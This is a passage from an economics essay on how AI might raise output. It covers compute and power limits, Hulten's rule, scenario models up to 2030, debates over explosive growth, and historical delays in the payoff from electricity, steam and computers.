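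He makes several strong assumptions. One is that a finite amount of compute can do every kind of work, including physical work and therapy. He answers the objection that people value the human touch by asking whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI as skilled as the world's best were available at any hour. Imas's art buyers suggest that some people would. He also assumes competitive markets, in which employers pay workers and the owners of compute exactly what each adds to output. A developer with no rivals could charge more than its compute was worth, and employers would then be willing to pay human workers more too.

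The amount of compute must also grow without limit, and the world is still very far from having enough for AI to do most of the work. If developers used all 40 million H100-equivalents for the system, they would have about 48 million worker-equivalents in the central case, compared with roughly 3.5 billion human workers. Matching the human workforce would take about 2.9 billion H100-equivalents, or 73 times the present stock. The stock would reach that size in about four years if it keeps tripling every year. Well before then, the ceiling could apply to particular jobs, such as programming, if the copies were concentrated in them.

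### Power, packaging and memory

Four more years of tripling look unlikely. Josh You of Epoch AI finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Supply can still jump, but every chip also needs memory, packaging and electricity. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

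The International Energy Agency expects data centres' electricity use to grow much more slowly than chip sales have. Its November 2026 outlook projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, twice as much as now. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the agency also warned of strain on power grids and equipment supply. Fewer than 100 large planned AI sites would together need 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same outlook.

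OpenAI's figures show roughly how many chips that electricity could run. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 1,000 terawatt-hours a year would run about 105 million H100-equivalents, if data centres did nothing else. OpenAI's computing power per watt had been rising by about a third a year. If this continued until the end of 2030, the same electricity would run about 440 million H100-equivalents. That is 11 times the present 40 million, whereas tripling every year for four years would multiply the present number by 81.

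Building more power stations alone wouldn't solve the problem. The IEA's June 2026 slides, *Key questions on energy and AI*, list memory and advanced packaging as bottlenecks, along with gas turbines, transformers, transmission lines and grid connections. Packaging joins the processor and its memory into a single unit, with connections fast enough to keep the processor supplied with data. A shortage of either can hold up finished processors. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on more capacity in 2026, and its customers still wanted more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* The IEA judges in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that these shortages make much faster growth less likely in the near term, but that investment in relieving them could allow it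 after 2030.

The number of AI workers can still grow much faster than the number of chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6× while its raw computing power grew only 2.6×. Better algorithms also reduce the computing each copy needs, by a factor of about 3 a year on the exam questions Gundlach and colleagues studied.

Suppose that limits on power hold the growth in chips to a factor of 1.8 a year, which would still bring the total to 440 million chips in four years. If better algorithms also cut the computing each copy needs by two-thirds every year, the 12 million worker-equivalents become about 65 million after one year and 350 million after two. In the invented job market above, the price would fall from $50 to $20 in the first year and to the cost of compute in the second. Without the better algorithms, there would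 be only about 130 million worker-equivalents after four years, and the price would still be $20. Developers could therefore have as little as a year of prices near the wage, and faster gains in efficiency would shorten that period.

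## From the value of one worker to national output

In the central estimate, 12 million worker-equivalents at $50 an hour would bring in $960 billion a year after the cost of compute. That would add only about 0.8% to world output of about $120 trillion, assuming the people the AI systems replaced found equally valuable work.

Multiplying workers by wages is reasonable here because 12 million is so small next to the 3.5 billion people who work. It becomes misleading as the number grows, because a wage measures roughly what one more worker adds to output, and that amount changes when there are many more workers. Suppose a country's workforce doubles, and labour earns 60% of its income. At the old wage, the new workers appear to add 60% to output. This estimate is too high at first, because everyone has to share the same buildings and machines, and in the standard textbook model output rises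 by only 52%. The estimate is too low in the long run if investors double the stock of buildings and machines too, because output then doubles.

It also assumes AI workers can do any job. Early human-level systems have no robot bodies, so adding more of them would supply more remote work, such as accounting, but no physical work, such as pouring concrete.

### Hulten's rule

Economists usually start from the part of the economy that becomes cheaper, instead of counting workers. The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that for small improvements in an efficient economy,

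*productivity gain ≈ share of the economy affected × cost saving*

Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If handling insurance claims makes up 1% of the economy and its cost falls by 20%, the country can produce everything it did before with 0.2% less labour and capital. It can use what it saves to produce other things, so TFP rises by about 0.2%. The rule is appealing because people can apply it without knowing how the industries depend on one another.

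In 2024 Daron Acemoglu and, separately, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used versions of this rule to forecast the effect of AI over ten years. Their forecasts differ tenfold. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the numbers they multiplied together.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy in tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
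| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

No single input explains the gap. If Acemoglu had adopted only Aghion and Bunel's figure for the tasks AI could affect, his gain would have risen to 2%. With only their cost saving, it would have been 1%. The gap is very large because several moderate disagreements in the same direction multiply together. The same could easily happen in any other estimate built from a chain of guesses, including the one for developers' profits.

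The inputs also date from 2024, and the higher ones seem more plausible now. In OpenAI's GDPval tests, GPT-5 did professional tasks for nearly 40% less than an expert, even including the cost of reviews and retries. That is about the saving Aghion and Bunel assumed. The share of tasks worth automating is harder to judge, and a human-level system would change it more than any other input.

Neither forecast was about AGI, and the formula underestimates the gain from AGI because it is only accurate for small changes. Suppose AI takes over every management, professional, sales and office job, which together employ about 62% of American workers. If AI cuts the cost of that work by 90% and labour earns 60% of income, the formula gives a 34% gain in output, which is far too little for automating most of a country's jobs.

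### When half the work becomes free

A simple example shows both how large the gain could be and what would limit it. Suppose output is the harmonic mean of many equally important tasks:

*output = 1 ÷ average of (1 ÷ amount of each task done)*

The smallest amounts matter most in a harmonic mean, and the tasks done least are bottlenecks. The harmonic mean of 1 and 100 is slightly less than 2, so doing a huge amount of one task hardly makes up for doing little of another.

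At first, workers do an amount 1 of every task, and output is 1. Then AI makes half of the tasks free and able to be done in unlimited amounts, so 1 ÷ amount falls to zero for those tasks. The average of 1 ÷ amount across all tasks falls from 1 to 0.5, and output doubles. This assumes that the replaced workers do nothing and the other workers stay on their current tasks.

If the replaced workers move to the remaining tasks, twice as many people do each one. The amount of each rises to 2, the average falls to 0.25, and output is four times its starting level. After that, additional AI workers of the same kind add nothing, but multiplying their number by a wage would still show a gain for each one.

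The result depends heavily on how much of the work AI can do.

| Share of tasks that become free | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Growth depends on the speed of the change as well as its size. Output grows by 9.7% a year if it takes 15 years for half of the tasks to become free and for the workers to move, and by 4.7% a year if it takes 30 years.

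The same economy shows where Hulten's rule goes wrong. Here the cost of half the tasks falls by different amounts, and workers move freely.

| Fall in the cost of half the tasks | Gain by Hulten's rule | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 25% | 37% |
| 90% | 45% | 131% |
| 99% | 49.5% | 231% |
| 100% | 50% | 300% |

The rule is almost exact for a 10% saving but much too low for large savings, because it can't give a gain of more than 50% when half of the economy is affected. Economists often write the rule with logarithms, and then its estimates for large savings are too high. For a 99% saving, that version gives a tenfold rise in output, when the true rise is 3.3-fold. It assumes that people keep spending half of their money on the automated tasks. In this economy, that share drops to 24% after a 90% fall in cost and 9% after a 99% fall, so further savings add little.

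Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, gave the idea its modern form, arguing that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that the productivity of machines has historically grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than that of labour and general improvements combined. Automation helped mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly, but the tasks left to people then slowed overall growth. Charles Jones, who worked on both papers, calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

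AI optimists find this unpersuasive. The essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* points out that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its basic parts ten years ago. Past automation can show how strongly bottlenecks hold back output, but not how soon machines will be able to do the remaining tasks.

The strength of the bottlenecks is uncertain too. Economists measure it by the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The harmonic mean has an elasticity of 0.5. If the elasticity were 1 or higher, free tasks could make up for scarce ones without limit, and output would not be capped at four times its original level. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

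Real work may not divide neatly into tasks. In an interview with Epoch AI, Phil Trammell repeats an example from Pamela Mishkin, one of the OpenAI researchers who rated which tasks language models could do. Mishkin had to email him about the weaknesses of task-based models of automation and then discuss the email with him on a call. A language model might have written the email faster, but she would have had to learn its wording before the call, so writing it herself was quicker. A task-by-task forecast would have predicted that AI would double her productivity, but AI was no use to her until it could take the call as well. Trammell concludes that automation's effects could arrive later than task-based models predict, and then more suddenly.

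### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to the American economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, published it in September.

The model divides work into single pieces, such as one review of one contract. Each piece goes to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper, and the pieces combine with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, as in the harmonic mean. AI affects only cognitive jobs, the 62% of employment in management, professional, sales and office work. Each scenario specifies how much of the country's work AI can do, how much of that work firms give it, and how far it lowers the cost of doing that work. It also specifies how often AI replaces a worker instead of helping one, and how many new tasks appear for people.

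The model then calculates the effects month by month. Wages for cognitive work fall slowly, so firms lay people off, and those people look for other jobs, mostly outside their old occupations. Automation also makes owning machines profitable, so investors supply more of them.

In the middle scenario, AI can do 30% of the work, firms use it on 40% of that, and the cost of each piece falls by 0.45 in logarithms, or 36%. Labour's share of income is 60%. Hulten's rule therefore gives

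*0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2%*

The exact answer is 2.9%, so the rule still works fairly well. GDP rises by much more, 8.3%, mainly because investment makes the country's capital stock 14% larger than it would have been.

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 0 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Fall in the cost of that work | none | 26% | 36% | 55% |
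| Share of AI use that replaces workers | none | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, above the path without AI | 0 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP, above the path without AI | 0 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The 15% growth in the extreme scenario depends mainly on how quickly firms hand work to AI. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could do about 14% of the country's work and that firms used it for about 10% of that, or 1.4% of all work. In the extreme scenario, this share of all work grows 21-fold in three and a half years. On their curves, it rises from about 17% to 30% during 2029, and that increase produces most of the 15% growth. In the middle scenario, the share grows less than ninefold over the same three and a half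 years.

The cost saving has to grow as well. The extreme scenario starts from the better results in field trials and at leading firms, then assumes that by 2030 AI more than doubles productivity on the work it does. It also assumes that firms use AI to replace workers 90% of the time. On Anthropic's products, that figure is now about half for people using the chat service and three-quarters for software that calls the model directly.

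A less visible assumption is that investment rises very quickly. The capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would have been without AI. In the model, capital is normally worth 3.5 years of GDP, so the extra capital is worth about two years of GDP, and investors have only three and a half years to build it. They would have to invest more than half of GDP each year on top of ordinary investment, which is about a fifth of GDP. Korinek and colleagues accept that this is more than Americans' past saving would pay for, but they argue that much of the new capital would be computing hardware, which investors around the world can finance and which takes only a year or two to build. If investors responded a third as strongly to higher returns, the GDP gain would fall from 32% to 21%. The shortages of power, packaging and memory make the lower figure look more realistic.

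The model omits some things that would raise growth, such as advances in robots. AI does increase research spending in the model, but this makes the economy's stock of ideas only 0.6% larger by 2030. Korinek and colleagues regard this effect as a lower bound because research in the model doesn't speed up AI itself. Even so, the 15% growth is partly a one-off. AI does nearly half of all cognitive work by 2030, so another increase of the same size would cover almost all the rest, leaving people with the physical work that AI can't do in the model.

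In the extreme scenario, the owners of capital receive almost all of the gain. Total labour income is only 0.5% higher than it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81% higher. But the capital stock is also so much larger that the average net return on capital rises only from 6.5% to 8.3% a year. An economy could therefore grow at an unprecedented rate without the typical investment becoming extremely profitable.

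Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for the scenarios. Peter McCrory, one of the paper's economists, said that they "are not predetermined", according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The economists also fed survey answers from 10,980 American adults into the model. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6% by 2030, close to the middle scenario. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to at least halve the time.

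### The case against double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI's abilities are growing extremely fast, but still think annual growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They recommend thinking about how rich a country will become before thinking about growth rates. A country that doubles its income in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, it becomes ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

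A slow start raises the growth rate needed later. If growth stays at 2% a year for the first five years, income must grow 6.1% a year for the remaining ten to double in 15 years.

Nothing in economic theory rules out an explosion. Moll and Imas show that a slightly extended textbook model can produce one, because automation lets the economy replace scarce labour with machines, and it can always build more machines. They argue that such models get this result only by making five assumptions, all of which would have to hold:

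- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of on things that still need human contact, messy human work or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
- Technology advances explosively because AI automates research and development.

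The second assumption fails in the harmonic-mean economy, where spending on the automated half falls to 9% of the total when its cost falls by 99%. The third assumption is weak in the extreme scenario, where nearly 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed and total labour income is almost the same as without AI. Korinek and colleagues leave out the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less and so cause further job losses.

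The claim that all five conditions must hold is probably too strong, though. The extreme scenario reaches 15% growth with almost no help from faster research and no automation of physical work. An explosion that lasted for decades might need all five, but a few years of double-digit growth might not. The conditions also aren't independent. An AI that could automate research would probably automate a lot of other work too, which would give investors more reason to pay for the machines. So the chance of all five holding may be higher than multiplying their separate chances would suggest. Multiplying gives 33% if each has an 80% chance, and 3% if each has a 50% chance.

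Moll has bet on his view, on terms agreed in August and set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if American GDP per person, after inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year at any time before the end of 2033. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. At those odds, the growth side breaks even on average if its chance of winning is 20%. Imas isn't a party to the bet. According to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), Moll's stake had doubled to $80,000 by November and Dwarkesh Patel had joined the growth side.

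The bet tests a narrower claim than the essay makes. If the economy grew by 12% a year from 2029 to 2033, Moll and Imas would be wrong about double-digit growth, but Moll would still win the bet. He would narrowly lose in the extreme scenario, whose 15.4% is a logarithmic rate, equal to an ordinary increase of nearly 17%, or about 16% per person. The odds may also understate how likely the growth side thinks it is to win, since it would be paid in a much richer country, where an extra $40,000 would matter less.

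### AGI taken literally

Cunningham reaches the opposite conclusion because he models AGI as extra labour that can do any job, including physical ones. He assumes that there are 100 million such workers at first, about one for each H100-equivalent he expects to exist in 2030, and that their number then doubles every year.

If the AI workers were all in the United States, which has about 170 million workers, the combined human and AI workforce would grow from 270 million to 370 million in the first year and to 570 million in the second. With labour's share of income at two-thirds, the standard model gives output growth of 23% in the first year and 33% in the second, even with no new capital. Cunningham gives a round figure of a third. Since higher output would also fund more capital, he expects GDP to roughly double every year before long. Growth would slow only when the economy ran short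 of land, energy or minerals.

Trammell also expects research to speed up. In a growth model developed by Jones, productivity growth is proportional to growth in the number of researchers. If that number doubled every year, instead of growing by 5%, productivity would grow 20 times as fast. Trammell doubts that the model holds for growth that fast. More engineers can improve an assembly line faster, but even an infinite number could improve it only so much in five minutes. He adds that the model could instead underestimate the speedup, because AI systems might coordinate on a large project much better than separate human minds do.

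Slow adoption doesn't change Cunningham's conclusion much. Suppose potential output doubles every year, but actual output closes only about 3.5% of the gap each year, a rate that would take 20 years to close half of a fixed gap. Output would grow by about 3% in the first year, 10% in the second and 55% in the fifth, by which time it would be nearly three times its original level. Growth speeds up because the gap grows so fast. The form of the delay matters at least as much as its length, because if each improvement instead took a fixed 20 years to reach the workplace, output would hardly change for two decades.

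He isn't persuaded by the objection about regulation either, because the rewards for evading the rules would grow with the potential gains. He says that even if people insisted on human teachers or therapists, the output of everything else would still double every year.

The weakest step is the number of workers. Cunningham counts each chip as a worker, but his definition requires workers that can also lay bricks and repair pipes, which a chip can't do without a robot body. Someone would have to build 100 million robots and then double the number every year. Without the robots, the chips are 100 million remote workers, and physical work becomes the bottleneck.

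Much of the disagreement with Moll and Imas is about definitions and dates. They forecast what will happen by about 2041, and say they aren't arguing about 2080 or 2100. Cunningham asks what would happen once AGI exists, and allows that it may be centuries away. If AI could do half of all tasks by 2041 and all of them by 2060, growth could stay in single digits through the period Moll and Imas forecast and then explode as Cunningham expects.

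Output also depends heavily on whether AI can do all tasks or only most of them. In the harmonic-mean economy, output can't exceed 100 times its original level when 90% of tasks are free, but it has no limit when all of them are. Cunningham is puzzled by a survey in which experts expected annual growth between 2025 and 2050 to be 1.5 percentage points higher if AI progress by 2030 is rapid than if it is slow. That would make the economy about 45% larger by 2050. He thinks the survey's rapid scenario is close to his AGI. But it describes systems that surpass people at *most* cognitive and physical tasks, so the experts may have expected the remaining tasks to hold growth back.

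Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups differ more in the beliefs they started with than in what they believe about AI. Modelling choices matter too. Researchers at Epoch AI found that their growth model still allowed very rapid growth after they added investor uncertainty and obstacles to workers changing jobs. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* concludes that explosive growth could happen in a wider range of circumstances than the researchers had thought. It acknowledges that no single model can include every bottleneck, but cautions that adding more and more of them to lower a model's growth predictions may just force it to give the expected answer.

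An early human-level system without a body is much closer to the AI in Korinek and colleagues' model than to the AI in Cunningham's. It could do much cognitive work but no physical work, so it might produce a few years of double-digit growth if it spread very quickly. The annual doubling in Cunningham's model would require robots.

### What GDP leaves out

One disagreement would remain even if both sides used the same definition and date. Suppose machines make most goods, their output doubles every year, and people spend 90% of their income on things that only other people can provide. Machine-made goods would account for a tenth of spending, so doubling their output would add no more than about 10% to GDP. Cunningham would be right that the output of machine-made goods was doubling, and Moll and Imas could still be right that GDP was not doubling.

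GDP also poorly captures the value of new products. Trammell imagines an economy in which people can consume only horses, by riding them, drinking their milk and using their skins. Ten horses count as twice the consumption of five, so measured consumption grows without limit as the number of horses does. Yet nobody there would ever live as well as a middle-class American does now. Ten times the GDP could mean ten times as much of what people already have, or it could include a cure for dementia, and the figure alone wouldn't show which.

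GDP also leaves out most work that people do for themselves. If a chatbot helps someone fill in a tax return, GDP includes the subscription but not the time saved. Korinek and colleagues leave such benefits out of their model. If the person used to pay an accountant $300 and now pays $20 for the chatbot, spending on tax advice falls by $280, even though the return is just as good. GDP recovers the difference only if the accountant finds other paid work and statisticians recognise that the same service has become cheaper.

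## Why earlier technologies paid late

How fast AI raises output depends heavily on how quickly firms hand work to it. People who expect this to take decades usually point to electricity. The economic historian Paul David drew on the same history in his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer" to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. The microprocessor was then about twenty years old. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) recounts that by 1900, about twenty years after Edison's light bulb and first power stations, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery.

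### Rebuilding the factory around the motor

A nineteenth-century factory usually had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

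American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. Most early users replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s some manufacturers gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, an arrangement engineers called group drive. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so these savings lowered total costs by less than 1%.

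The big gain came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order the work was done, move heavy parts by crane and let in more light. An engineering professor who summarised manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

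Yet unit drive became the most common method only after the First World War, and Devine's figures show that the gain came late to manufacturing as a whole.

| Year | Motors' share of factory drive | Output per hour worked, change over ten years | Output per unit of capital, change over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | +15% | −10% |
| 1909 | 25% | +14% | −15% |
| 1919 | 53% | +12% | −18% |
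| 1929 | 78% | +72% | +52% |

Electric motors already supplied more than half of factories' power in 1919, but many still turned shafts in old buildings. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so a few lucky inventions can't explain the increase.

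David's main explanation for the wait is that the old factories still worked. Suppose an old steam-powered plant spends $80 on wages, materials and fuel for each item it makes. A new electric plant would spend $65 on these, plus $20 to pay for the building and machines, for a total of $85. A firm starting from nothing would choose the electric plant, because a new steam plant would cost $80 per item plus a similar sum for construction. But the owner of the old steam plant has already paid for it, so they keep it until it wears out or a new electric plant would save more than $20 per item in running costs.

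Electric motors explain only part of the American productivity surge of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave firms another reason to reorganise. Investment in new plants was also high. British factories electrified too, but total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937.

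### Waiting for a better steam engine

Electric motors were good enough to transform factories long before most factories were ready to use them. With steam, much of the delay came from the engine itself. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830, according to *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003). Even then, steam engines made up only about 1.5% of the country's capital stock.

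Steam power paid late because early engines burned too much coal. To deliver the same power, an engine from before Watt's time needed about 30 pounds of coal, Watt's needed 12.5, a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century needed 5, and an engine of the early twentieth century needed 2. High-pressure engines required stronger boilers, and became worthwhile for textile mills only from the 1840s. Crafts finds that steam contributed most to British productivity growth in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent.

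A mill owner beside a fast river in 1790 had good reason to ignore steam, because the engine was a bad buy. It could become a good one without any change in the owner's habits or organisation. In the United States, the annual cost of a unit of steam power took about 70 years to fall by 80%, whereas the cost of achieving a given AI benchmark score has recently fallen by that much in about a year.

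### Computers and Solow's remark

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) puts American total factor productivity growth at about 1.4% a year from 1929 to 1966 and 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989.

Some economists blamed the slowdown on the statistics, which are poor at counting new products and improvements in quality. An official commission estimated in the 1990s that the consumer price index overstated the annual rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points. Overstating inflation understates growth in output. David tried adding 0.6 to 1.1 points a year to growth after 1966, but made no correction for earlier years. This generous adjustment still left 0.3 to 0.8 points of the 1.4-point slowdown unexplained.

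Other economists thought that enthusiasts had oversold computers. In 1979 computers provided only about 0.6% of the services that American businesses got from all their equipment, which was too little to move national figures. The share had reached nearly 14% by 1990, but a personal computer could cost a firm ten times its purchase price, including support, training and lost time. Staff also used some of the time they saved to produce fancier documents.

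David argued that the gains were real but would take decades to arrive, because firms had to reorganise around computers as they had around motors. He saw some truth in all three explanations. They can also reinforce one another, since a firm that is reorganising may waste some money and create some value that nobody records.

The later figures seemed to support him. Output per hour in American business grew by only 0.8% a year between 1988 and 1996, but growth was back to about 2% by the end of the decade. The improvement didn't last. Syverson (2022) reports in a set of lecture slides, *The Productivity J-Curve*, that growth in output per hour slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In Australia, it fell from 2.2% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.2% in 2005–2021. Someone who expected computers to follow electricity would have been right about the delay,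 but might have expected a longer boom.

In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts doubts that there was much of a paradox to explain. By his comparison, computers and communications equipment added about 0.7 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain. He suggests that the real puzzle is why economists expected more from computers sooner. Other factors were holding productivity back at the time, so a useful technology could spread while overall productivity growth stayed weak.

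### Six causes of delay

The three histories contain at least six separate causes of delay.

- Early versions were poor or expensive. Besides the coal-hungry steam engines, most electric motors before 1885 had less than one horsepower.
- Partner inventions were missing. Cheap electricity from a distant power station needed alternating current and the steam turbine. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines to work with motors, and in 1904 several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted only 30% of their products.
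- Old equipment still worked. One shoe factory in Maine was using an electric motor to turn its old line shafts as late as 1962.
- Users had to learn. Architects and engineers had to work out the details of electric factories in many industries and places. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering work free, partly because a badly planned conversion might not raise output at all.
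- Organisations had to change. David argues that personal computers helped individuals write reports and analyse figures, but that firms mostly fitted them into existing routines and did little to change how groups worked together.
- Rules had to change. American power companies could build regional networks more easily once they had largely escaped regulation by individual towns. The real price of electricity fell by 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, but by 10% a year between 1912 and 1920.

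The length of the delay depends on whether these obstacles come one after another or at the same time. If cheap power takes 15 years to arrive and redesigning factories takes 10, manufacturers who start redesigning at once will be ready in 15 years. If they can't start until power is cheap, they will need 25. Eliminating the need for a redesign would therefore save no time in the first case and 10 years in the second.

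Some obstacles are also easier to remove with money than others. A power company can pay for a customer's engineering, as Detroit Edison did, but it can't easily make a factory in good condition wear out sooner.

### The productivity J-curve

Measured productivity can fall even while firms are making progress. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) attributes this to intangible investment, such as training staff and designing new ways of working. When a firm builds a warehouse, statisticians count the warehouse as output. When it spends the same sum on redesigning how orders move through the company, they count the hours worked but mostly miss the new process, so productivity appears to fall. Later the new process helps the firm produce more. Statisticians then count the extra goods but not the process as an input, so productivity appears to rise by more than it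 has. Plotted over time, the error dips and then climbs, like a J.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each cost $100,000 a year and produce goods worth the same amount. It adopts a new technology and takes 10 workers off production in the first year to redesign its processes, 20 in the second and 10 in the third. Each $1 million of redesign work raises the output of every production worker by $5,000 a year, starting the following year. Like a machine, the new process also costs $250,000 a year in interest and wear for each $1 million spent.

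| Year | Goods produced | Redesign work | Yearly cost of new processes | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9.0 million | $1 million | none | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | $8.4 million | $2 million | $0.25 million | 84 | 101 |
| 3 | $10.35 million | $1 million | $0.75 million | 104 | 106 |
| 4 | $12.0 million | none | $1 million | 120 | 109 |
| 5 | $12.0 million | none | $1 million | 120 | 109 |

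Both measures start at 100 before the change. Measured productivity is the value of the goods divided by the $10 million wage bill. True productivity also counts the redesign work as output and the yearly cost of the new processes as an input. In the second year, for instance, true productivity is $10.4 million divided by $10.25 million.

An economist with only the official figures would see a 16% fall by the second year, then a 43% rise over the next two. The real improvement over the whole period was 9%. By the fifth year the firm has stopped changing and measured growth is again correct at zero, but the measured level is still too high.

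Part of the apparent drop in productivity is an illusion, but the firm does have fewer goods to sell. It takes until the fifth year for its total production to catch up with what it would have made without the change. A firm short of cash might reasonably put off the redesign, even if it was sure of the eventual gain.

The error in measured growth depends on whether firms' hidden investment in processes and skills is growing faster or slower than the stock they have already built up. Early in a technology's life, investment grows faster, so the official figures are too low. Once the two grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if firms are still investing heavily. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore expect little error from research and development, because firms have been spending steadily on it for decades.

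Hidden investment is hard to measure directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices. If investors value a firm at much more than the cost of its buildings and machines, the difference may be the value of its processes and skills. One earlier study found that each dollar of computer equipment was associated with as much as $12 of market value. In the 2021 published version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting the hidden investment linked to computers and software would make American TFP 15.9% higher than the official figure at the end of 2017.

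Share prices are an unreliable basis for this adjustment. A firm can also be worth more than its equipment because it faces little competition or because investors are too optimistic, and well-run firms may simply buy more computers. The adjustment also explains little of the slowdown after 2004. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap at 11.3% by the end of 2004, and it widened by only about 0.3% a year afterwards.

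### How far the pattern holds

Economists studied electricity and computers so closely because their delayed payoff was puzzling. Inventions that pay off at once pose no such puzzle, so looking only at the famous cases makes long delays seem normal. Those cases also leave out inventions that never paid off, which biases the sample in the opposite direction. David and Wright are wary of how freely economists now use the idea of a general purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving and finds uses across the economy. Published lists of these technologies include the waterwheel, lasers and the factory system, and David and Wright doubt that history has been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

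Some technologies spread much faster. Britain's first major railway opened in 1830, and by 1855 the country's railways were worth 30% of a year's GDP. Railways used the same basic steam technology that factories had been slow to adopt. They may have spread faster partly because a railway company could build a complete new system, whereas a factory owner had to alter an existing one.

Latecomers can also skip some of the delay, because the pioneers have already made the expensive mistakes. Britain was well behind the United States in building large power networks, but its factories had caught up in their use of electricity by the end of the 1930s. Japan's factories used steam only briefly before switching to electricity.

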